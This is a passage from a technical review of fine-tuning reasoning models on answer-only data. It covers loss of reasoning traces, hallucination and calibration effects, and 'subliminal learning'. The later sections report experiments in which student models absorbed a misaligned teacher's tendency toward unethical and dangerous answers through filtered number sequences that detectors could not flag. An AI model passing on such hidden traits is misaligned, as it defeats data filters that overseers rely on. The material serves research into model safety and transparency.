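|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 |
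| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 |

Three of the four models gained about 20 to 25 points in chemistry accuracy while their reasoning traces disappeared, so someone who checked only accuracy would have called the training a success. Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell quickly, to about 10% after 400 steps (1,600 examples) and to zero by step 700, just after the first pass through the data.

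On GSM8K, accuracy fell by more than 15 points for three models and by about two for Nemotron. The large falls would have warned a developer that something was wrong but wouldn't have shown the cause. When Qwen3-8B still wrote a valid trace, it was right 98.4% of the time. Judging from the other figures, it was also right about 94% of the time when its trace was empty, so nearly all of the loss came from the 18% of outputs whose traces never finished. Skipping the trace did lower Llama-R1's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 76% with a trace and about 61% without one.

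Olmo failed differently. More than half of its GSM8K outputs had an unfinished trace, rather than an empty or missing one, and almost all of these stopped long before the length limit. This may be because Olmo's template supplies the opening think tag. A model that has learned to answer immediately would then write its answer inside the think block and stop, and the scoring program would find no answer. If so, some of the 55-point drop in accuracy comes from the format. The researchers suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

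The traces that models still produced after training were about as good as before. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 Qwen3-8B traces on GSM8K correct before training and 92 of 100 afterwards.

Qwen3-14B also lost its reasoning traces on chemistry, and Qwen3-8B lost them after training on mathematics or code. Qwen3-8B's loss was usually most severe in the subject it had trained on. Lower learning rates delayed the loss, but the models also learned less chemistry. The experiments included no model above 14 billion parameters and no training method other than LoRA. Each test had 256 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

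### Four ways to write a missing trace

A reasoning model normally writes a trace before its answer, so anyone training one on data without traces must decide what to put in the trace's place. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* compares four formats for this data. Each row of the table shows one training example from left to right. The model learns to predict the parts marked "trained" and receives the parts marked "masked" only as context.

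| Format | Question | Opening think tag | Closing think tag | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | trained | trained | trained | trained |
| No block | trained | absent | absent | trained |
| Block excluded from the loss | trained | masked | masked | trained |
| Loss on the response only | masked | masked | masked | trained |

The empty block looks harmless, but it rewards the model for writing nothing. Write $o$ for the opening tag and $c$ for the closing tag. Leaving out the question, the loss for one example is

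$$-\log p_\theta(o \mid Q) - \log p_\theta(c \mid Q, o) - \sum_{t=1}^{|A|} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid Q, o, c, a_{<t})$$

The middle term is smallest when the model closes the block right after opening it. A reasoning model almost never does this at first. If it gives the closing tag a probability of one in 10,000, the term is 9.2, far more than a typical answer token contributes. At 99%, the term is 0.01. The right token here is also the same in every example, so the model can learn it without learning any chemistry.

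A model trained on answers with the think block removed learns to start with the first word of the answer, where it would previously have opened a think block.

Masking the block removes the first two terms. The model still reads the empty block and learns which answer should follow it, but it is no longer directly trained to produce the block. When a user asks a question without an empty block after it, the model can still start a trace. Masking the question as well doesn't directly affect the trace.

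The next table gives the valid reasoning rate after training, in percent, first on chemistry and then on GSM8K. The last column is for a more expensive remedy, which used GPT-5-mini to write traces for about 90% of the training examples and left the rest without traces.

| Model | Empty block | No block | Block excluded | Response only | Added traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 / 60 | 0 / 96 | 81 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
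| Nemotron-7B | 0 / 100 | 0 / 99 | 75 / 100 | 82 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71 / 100 | 0 / 59 | 62 / 100 | 54 / 99 | 98 / 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 62 / 80 | 59 / 45 | 62 / 69 | 71 / 53 | 24 / 22 |

Masking worked well for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron. But Llama-R1 kept more of its chemistry traces with an ordinary empty block than with masking. This doesn't follow from the argument about the loss, and the researchers don't explain it. The default format did worse than the other unmasked format for Qwen3-8B, Llama-R1 and Olmo, so a builder can't rely on it.

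Much of the accuracy gap between masking and empty blocks seems to come from unfinished traces. Qwen3-8B scored 54.1% on chemistry after training with empty blocks and 42.8% with the blocks masked, but 18% of the masked model's traces never finished and were counted as wrong. When it completed a valid trace, it scored 52.5%. That figure is a little too high for a fair comparison if, as is probable, the unfinished traces belong to harder questions. Even before training, 27% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry traces were unfinished.

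The added traces preserved reasoning best in three models, but these traces were short summaries that GPT-5-mini wrote after seeing the correct answer. The valid reasoning rate counts such a summary the same as a long search with several attempts, so a rate of 99% doesn't show that the model still reasons as it did before. For Olmo, the added traces were the worst option, even though they all had a closing tag.

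### How Qwen3 keeps both modes

Qwen deliberately trained Qwen3 on examples with empty thinking blocks, and the model kept its ability to reason. Qwen first taught the model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with reasoning traces and examples with empty blocks. The model had written the examples with traces itself, and Qwen had filtered them for quality. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt indicated whether the model should reason before answering. Some of the examples with traces had no flag, so that reasoning became the default. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for obeying the flags.

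Qwen's model keeps its ability to reason because its training data mixes examples with and without reasoning and uses flags to distinguish them. In the chemistry data, every example closes the reasoning block immediately and nothing in the question explains why, so the simplest thing for the model to learn is to always close it immediately. In Qwen's data, the model has to close the block immediately after a no-think flag and keep writing otherwise, so it can predict both kinds of example well only by learning what the flag means. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes using the same mixture of flagged formats to preserve both modes in a scientific model.

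A controlled experiment in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples with traces and another on a mixture of the same size, with about four direct answers for every five examples with traces. With thinking on, the two scored 86.7% and 86.1% on MATH500. Training on direct answers therefore did almost no harm to reasoning when the model also trained on labelled examples with traces.

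The direct mode was harder to keep free of reasoning. With thinking off, the mixed model wrote 2,971 tokens on average, while a model trained only on direct answers wrote 430. The extra text was useful, since the mixed model scored 77.4% and the direct-only model 53.1%. In a test with 20,000 examples, training on traces first and the mixture second, as Qwen did, cut the length of direct answers from 2,214 to 870 tokens. Using different questions for the two modes also shortened direct answers, with almost no change in accuracy.

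Training can also make a finished model reason in its direct mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* trained Qwen3 models with thinking off to match the token probabilities of a copy with thinking on. The students began to reason in their answers, and in some settings up to 69.9% of their outputs contained a second closing tag. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics competitions rose from 19.3% to as much as 44.6%. When the teacher copy also had thinking off, the student's average with thinking on stayed at about 65%, slightly above its starting point. These students trained on their own text, written after an empty thinking block that the loss didn't cover. Training in the direct mode therefore needn't damage the thinking mode.

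A builder with answer-only data can borrow parts of Qwen's method. Qwen's *MS-SWIFT*, a guide to fine-tuning its models, suggests either leaving the empty thinking block out of the loss or adding the no-think flag to each question. ModelScope's *Qwen3 Best Practices* recommends leaving out the block. The flag can only help if the model has already been trained to follow it, and *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* didn't test the flag. Mixing in some examples with traces, which the model could generate itself, would be closer to what Qwen did.

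In July 2025, Qwen switched from combined models to separate thinking and instruct versions. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal. Qwen attributed the change to community feedback and further research. Qwen3.6, a 2026 model, has both modes again and thinks by default, according to the documentation for SGLang, a program for running language models.

### When the teacher's style gets in the way

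Adding a strong teacher's reasoning traces to the training data can make a student model worse, even though it seems the obvious way to protect the student's reasoning. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gpt-oss-120b's traces and answers for 80,000 programming prompts. The student's scores fell on all four coding benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues blame the difference in style. They divide a trace into text that solves the problem, such as code and calculations, and text that connects the steps, such as "Okay, let's see" or "wait". Qwen3-8B already has a firmly established style for the connecting text. Training it to copy another model's style changes weights it also uses to solve problems, without teaching it anything about programming.

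Their remedy, TESSY, has the teacher and the student write each trace together:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, since traces usually open with a stock phrase.
2. A small model finds where the connecting text ends and deletes everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues for up to 20 tokens, and another small model cuts its text where the problem-solving part ends.
4. They alternate until the trace is complete, and the student writes the final answer alone.

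The teacher still wrote up to 77.65% of the tokens. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage scores after training on several kinds of data.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.09 | 49.58 | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Teacher's trace and answer | 41.32 | 36.57 | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Student's trace, teacher's answer | 35.33 | 33.14 | 21.39 | 14.01 |
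| Teacher's trace, student's answer | 47.90 | 43.43 | 24.36 | 12.50 |
| Student's trace and answer, written from the teacher's solution | 51.50 | 43.43 | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| TESSY | 62.87 | 55.43 | 36.69 | 25.43 |

TESSY raised all four scores, by 5.85 to 11.34 points. It helped more when the teacher's style was further from the student's. It beat data from the teacher alone by 16.79 points with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, 3.45 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.07 with a larger Qwen3 model.

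The third row is the most relevant to anyone who uses a teacher's answers without its traces. The student wrote the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the answer, and three of the four scores were even lower than with the teacher's full output. Training on a teacher's answers can evidently do as much damage as training on its traces, at least when the answers follow reasoning the teacher didn't write.

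Style probably explains only part of the decline, since the student also got worse when it wrote everything itself from the teacher's solution. TESSY's responses may be better training data, because they were right more often than the teacher's own when both were limited to 40,000 tokens (by 10.99 points on OJBench). The teacher did slightly better only with a limit of 64,000, so many of its traces were probably too long. Training for up to nine epochs may also have contributed to the decline.

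The damage also depends on the student model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model, improved slightly after training on the teacher's data, and so did the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has no reasoning behavior to lose. But even with TESSY's data, the base model finished well below the reasoning model trained on the same data.

### What is left to inspect

When a model stops writing reasoning traces, developers can no longer read them to find out why it made a mistake. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Traces matter here because the output otherwise contains no reason for the assistant's silence.

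They trained Qwen3-8B on the decisions alone and measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both decisions equal weight. The trained model scored 0.620 when it answered directly. With thinking on, it scored 0.367, down from 0.536 before training. A developer could no longer get a useful explanation by switching thinking back on, because doing so made the decisions much worse. Qwen3-30B improved with thinking on after similar training, from 0.494 to 0.562, though it scored higher, 0.713, when it answered directly.

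Mendi and Bent also trained Qwen3-8B on its own traces with the loss computed only on the decision. It still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. They had kept only traces that already led to the right decision, so the model had little to learn from them.

When a model stops producing a trace, that is not evidence that it is hiding anything. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* also warns that treating a valid trace as proof of sound reasoning could create false confidence. How much of the working a reader loses also depends on the training answers. The chemistry answers included explanations, so the models trained on them had examples of how to show their working outside a trace, while a model trained on option letters may give the reader only a letter.

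## Answers beyond what the student knows, and false confidence

Readers who can't see how a model reached its answer tend to rely on how sure it sounds. Training a student model on answers with the reasoning removed may make it sound surer than it should.

Suppose a question asks when a small observatory opened. The teacher's trace includes two possible years and rules out the later one because the founder had died by then. The answer part, "The observatory opened in 1887," matches the reference answer, so the verifier accepts it. The student's earlier training data didn't mention the observatory, and the student can't work out the year from the question. Training on this example still rewards it for stating a specific year without hesitation. After many such examples, it may respond to any question about an obscure place with a plausible invention, which researchers call a hallucination.

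A correctness filter doesn't prevent this, because every answer in the training set is right. A pair that harms one student would be harmless to another that already knew the date. A student can also be unable to do a calculation because it takes more sequential steps than the student can do before it has to answer.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

This was mostly a conjecture until Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it on Google's PaLM 2-S base model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used questions made from Wikidata facts, such as "Where is Paris located?", with bare answers. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question.

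| Category | The base model's attempts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No attempt right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. With further training, the model memorized them and its accuracy on other questions fell. A linear formula described the results well:

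$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

The damage was worst in a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, this model's accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

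### What later studies confirmed and changed

The main finding held when Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the models learned new facts, but stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

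They explain the drop differently, however. They taught a model invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had name-like labels, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the name-like labels lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the model had simply learned to guess, both should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts instead overwrite old facts about similar things. In their model of memory, learning a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to

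$$\eta\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the $k$s are the model's internal representations of the two subjects. Questions written from web documents are mostly about real people, places and substances, so they would overlap heavily with what the student already knows.

Stopping early may also offer less protection than the 2024 results suggested. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a field of study, and controlled which of these facts a model had seen before fine-tuning. After three epochs, a normal length of training, making every fact about one attribute new had cut accuracy on questions about that attribute by more than half. The same number of new facts did less harm when the training data also included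 familiar facts of the same kind. A small set of questions from a field wholly new to the student could therefore do more harm than a larger set that mixes new and familiar material.

Dang and colleagues also found losses when the training answers contained written steps, such as "Darreus Hsiao's major is Dentistry. Dentistry belongs to Medicine." So including a derivation in the answer doesn't solve the problem if the derivation starts from a fact the student doesn't know.

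In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary chat data rather than isolated facts. They split the replies in Open Assistant into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall each one. It could not recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. They then trained the model on three versions of the data, which had the same prompts and 302 refusals but different shares of known claims. They tested the trained models by asking for descriptions of 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and biographies of 500 people.

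| Known claims in training answers | Supported claims, WildHalu | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was more accurate and refused far more often, although all three versions of the training data contained the same refusals. Answers full of unfamiliar claims evidently taught the other two models to answer rather than refuse. Only partly reducing the unfamiliar claims didn't help, which doesn't fit the linear trend in the 2024 results. But the experiment used one small model and an automatic fact-checker, and the training answers with fewer known claims were also shorter.

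Becker and colleagues ran the same tests on the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, whose training data includes stripped answers. After SFT, it refused only 9 of the 500 biographies, and the evidence supported 30.7% of its claims. After preference tuning and reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and the evidence supported 51.8% of its claims. The known stripped examples make up less than 5% of Olmo's SFT data, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of stripping, but they suggest that later training can reduce the overconfidence that remains after SFT.

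### Copying the style of a stronger model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a confident style can easily hide missing knowledge. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users posted online. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

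The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the LLaMA model's outputs had an authoritative tone before training and 98% did after, the same as for ChatGPT. But the 13B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15. One answer comparing two machine learning algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Raters without expertise could easily miss such errors.

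Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled Natural Questions, the 13B model scored 27, close to ChatGPT's 31.

Later distillation results contradict the paper's broader claim that imitation does little for problem solving. Li and colleagues' student improved on graduate-level science questions after training on R1's answers alone, and students trained on full traces have improved much more. These students started from stronger base models, and their training questions were closer to the tests, so their training resembles the narrow imitation that already worked in 2023. The claim has held up better for factual knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on R1's answers gave better results than training on the original responses in mathematics, but not in general knowledge.

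### Doubts that stay in the trace

Stripping may add to the false confidence, because a teacher's trace can contain doubts that its answer leaves out. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this by counting words such as "perhaps", "might" and "unclear" in models' responses to moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Hedging fell from the trace to the answer's explanation by 34% for DeepSeek-R1, 31% for QwQ-32B and 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the hedging therefore remained, even though the models had to give a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation. An answer containing only an option letter would keep none of it.

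In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) looked for doubts that models expressed in their reasoning but left out of their answers. They asked models about videos in which a wall hid the outcome or the clip ended too soon, then examined about 100 confident, unfounded answers from each of several models. The rate of suppressed doubt was highest for Qwen3-VL's thinking version, where 24% of these answers followed a trace that expressed doubt and the rest followed traces that expressed none. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that most reasoning models given unanswerable text questions notice the missing premise within the first few steps, yet seldom decline to answer.

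These measurements cover contested or unanswerable questions. Nobody seems to have measured how often correct answers that pass a verifier omit doubt that appears in the trace.

Removing the reasoning discards expressions of doubt that would have been useful for judging whether an answer is correct. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that hedging was much more common in reasoning models' wrong responses than in their right ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured uncertainty along the reasoning trace without relying on hedging words, and found that the way it changed strongly predicted whether the answer to a mathematics or logic problem was correct.

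The wording of a reasoning trace doesn't reliably show how sure the model is. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found words like "wait" about as often after a model had settled on its answer as before. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), a judge model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B averaged 0.75 on AIME problems, where it was right 87% of the time, and 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where it was right 11% of the time. Its decisiveness fell much less than its accuracy. Copying hedges from a teacher's reasoning trace into its answers would therefore give the student only a weak signal of how sure the teacher was.

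### Calibration after training on answers

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. That confidence can be a probability inside the model or a statement in its text, and answer-only training may affect the two differently.

The SFT loss doesn't directly reward false certainty in the probabilities. If the student can only narrow the year the observatory opened to four equally likely options, it gets the lowest average loss on such questions by giving each year 25%. But a user sees only one of the four, stated as flatly as the teacher stated a year it had worked out, so the text doesn't show the student's uncertainty. Training repeatedly on the same examples can also make the probabilities overconfident, because the student memorizes the answers.

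A student's calibration also depends on how its training answers are chosen. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained on the teacher's full distribution of predictions were well calibrated against the real data, while students trained on only the teacher's top choice were calibrated against those choices. A majority vote also reduces the teacher's predictions to a single top choice. If that choice is wrong for a fifth of the questions, a student that predicts it perfectly will be certain of every answer, including the fifth that are wrong.

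Even training a student to match the teacher's probabilities doesn't prevent false confidence if the teacher is overconfident. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had 74.5% average confidence but 44.7% accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions. The student trained on its probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines a closer analogy to stripping, in which the teacher sees evidence that the student doesn't. A hidden trace $T$ plays a similar role, because it makes the answer more predictable on average:

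$$H(A \mid Q, T) \le H(A \mid Q)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. In the paper's method, the student writes its own text and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it learns the certainty on the left without the evidence behind it. Answer-only SFT trains on sampled answers instead, and its target has the higher entropy on the right. The student's probabilities may therefore be less overconfident than in that experiment, but it still learns its phrasing from a teacher that had already reached an answer. The teacher's certainty isn't strong evidence that the answer is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' confidence in their answers to image questions rose along the reasoning trace almost equally fast for right and wrong answers.

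As of late 2026, no published study seemed to have measured hallucination or calibration in students trained on a reasoning model's stripped answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that even the broader question of whether calibration carries over to smaller student agents was largely untested. A direct test could sort questions by what the student knows, as in the 2024 experiment, then compare students trained on stripped answers with students trained on full traces.

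### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to drop the questions that the student can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that this prevented most of the damage from long training and did almost no harm when they stopped early. But some doubtful questions are worth keeping, since the model trained on maybe-known facts scored 43.6%, while the one trained only on highly known facts scored 40.5%. Sorting the questions also takes a lot of compute. At 170 attempts per question, NaturalReasoning's 2.8 million questions would need 476 million attempts.

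This remedy conflicts with the finding in *NaturalThoughts* that hard questions make better training data, although the student in that study was trained on full reasoning traces. A student can fail a question because it lacks a fact or because it can't do the steps, and the experiments on new knowledge mainly concern missing facts. Letting the student reason before it answers would help a builder tell which caused the failure.

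Another option is to keep the question and replace the answer with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this for the half of a dataset that the model didn't already know, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% for the model trained on the original answers. It also gave fewer right answers, about 36% instead of 43%.

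For longer answers, Becker and colleagues removed only the claims that the student couldn't recall and had another model rewrite the rest. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by almost half. The student also refused more questions that it should have answered.

If the builder can't change the data, changes to the training can help. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the student:

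$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{earlier}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The student still learned the new facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the drop from the peak was 1.7 points instead of 7.4. Dang and colleagues got a substantial improvement by adding a small amount of familiar data near the end of training.

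A builder can keep the teacher's uncertainty by asking the teacher to state it in the answer. When Pramono and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, most declined to answer unanswerable questions far more often, with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones. Degrees of doubt are harder to obtain, since Gani and colleagues found that prompts for honest hedging mostly failed with reasoning models. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) instead calculates an uncertainty score from the hedging and checking in a reasoning trace. A builder could calculate such a score before removing the reasoning and add a matching statement of uncertainty to the answer, though nobody seems to have trained a student this way.

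It may also be a mistake to train the student to copy the teacher's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a student's pattern of confidence follows the labels it trains on, even outside the training subject. If the teacher is 90% sure of an answer that the student would get right 30% of the time, training on a 90% label teaches the student to overstate what it knows. The student's own success rate over repeated attempts would be a better label.

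## Traits that pass from teacher to student through filtered data

A student can pick up other traits besides false confidence from its teacher's answers. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference or a harmful tendency from filtered data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026. A dataset builder who deletes the reasoning traces and checks every answer could still pass on traits of the teacher that no answer mentions.

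### An owl in a list of numbers

The best-known experiment uses two copies of one model. The researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The second copy, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl much more often than it did before training. A control student trains on numbers from a copy without the owl prompt, to check that training on numbers doesn't have this effect by itself.

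Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning as training data, after filtering out explicit and subtle references to the trait. The effect was strongest when the training data consisted of numbers.

Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes another version in which the teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave malicious answers. Students trained on its number sequences were more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

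Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. In a similar check, Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers from a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

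### Why a shared starting point matters

According to Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher picks up the teacher's traits when training moves its outputs towards the teacher's. A short calculation for a single small training step shows why.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change $\varepsilon\delta$, so its weights are $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\delta$. The student takes one step to bring its output on some input $x$ closer to the teacher's. Write $J$ for the matrix of how the output on $x$ responds to each weight, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. With a squared-error loss, the student's weights change by approximately

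$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J\,\delta$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever $x$ is. If the teacher's change came from a training step that made it prefer owls, then a student that imitates the teacher's numbers either moves slightly towards preferring owls or stays where it is. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different, and its step may point away from the teacher's change.

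This calculation gives a direction but not a size. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full output, while ordinary SFT uses sampled text and thousands of steps. A teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt has the same weights, so $\delta$ is zero and the argument doesn't apply.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in one direction. The paper reports that a prompt giving the teacher a trait, such as the owl prompt, acts on it much as a steering vector would. When the researchers removed the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model without such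 a prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the trait. The student develops a similar vector during training because this is an efficient way to predict the teacher's slightly unusual numbers. Undoing this change in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

The explanation also predicts which traits pass. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the untrained model never made it name the animal, and students didn't learn a preference for those animals from numbers either.

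### Replications that disagree

Van der Weijden and colleagues used the same settings on three open models, with 10,000 filtered replies per trait. The largest effect they describe was in Qwen2.5-7B, which named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies after training on ordinary numbers and in about 78% after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. Gemma 3 showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Their new tests covered only preferences, so they did not measure how reliably the misaligned teacher's behaviour passes on.

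Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, and it depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies when tested with the neutral system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

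In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues accept part of this but reject the conclusion. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of training. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest possible adapter. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting weights, which a cautious developer might add for safety, also strengthened the transfer. So did more data, as long as the examples were new. With enough data, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more than a small adapter did. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect of data size in models that also read images.

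Instruction-tuning datasets have millions of examples, so a builder can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent traits from passing to the student. But most large mixtures contain answers from several teachers, and nobody seems to have measured how much mixing teachers weakens each one's influence through unrelated data.

### Which pipelines meet the condition

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits largely failed to transfer when the teacher and student had different base models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer across base models.

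Some pipelines do share a base model, including Yu, Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiment, Qwen3's training on reasoning examples it had written itself, and *ThinkSwitch*. Blank and colleagues tested the thinking and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B and found that each one's steering vectors also helped predict text written by the other under the same kind of prompt. Different post-training therefore doesn't seem to prevent traits from passing between models, although they didn't train one version on the other's answers.

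In most other pipelines, the teacher and student have different starting weights. Examples include Wang and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and Ai2's use of QwQ-32B's answers for Olmo 3. Boizard and colleagues' Qwen3 teacher and Qwen2.5 students also have different starting weights, despite the shared brand. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is therefore mainly a risk when a company trains a model on answers from another version of the same model. This is an inference from laboratory experiments with artificial traits, because none of these pipelines has been tested for subliminal learning.

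### Traits that cross between base models

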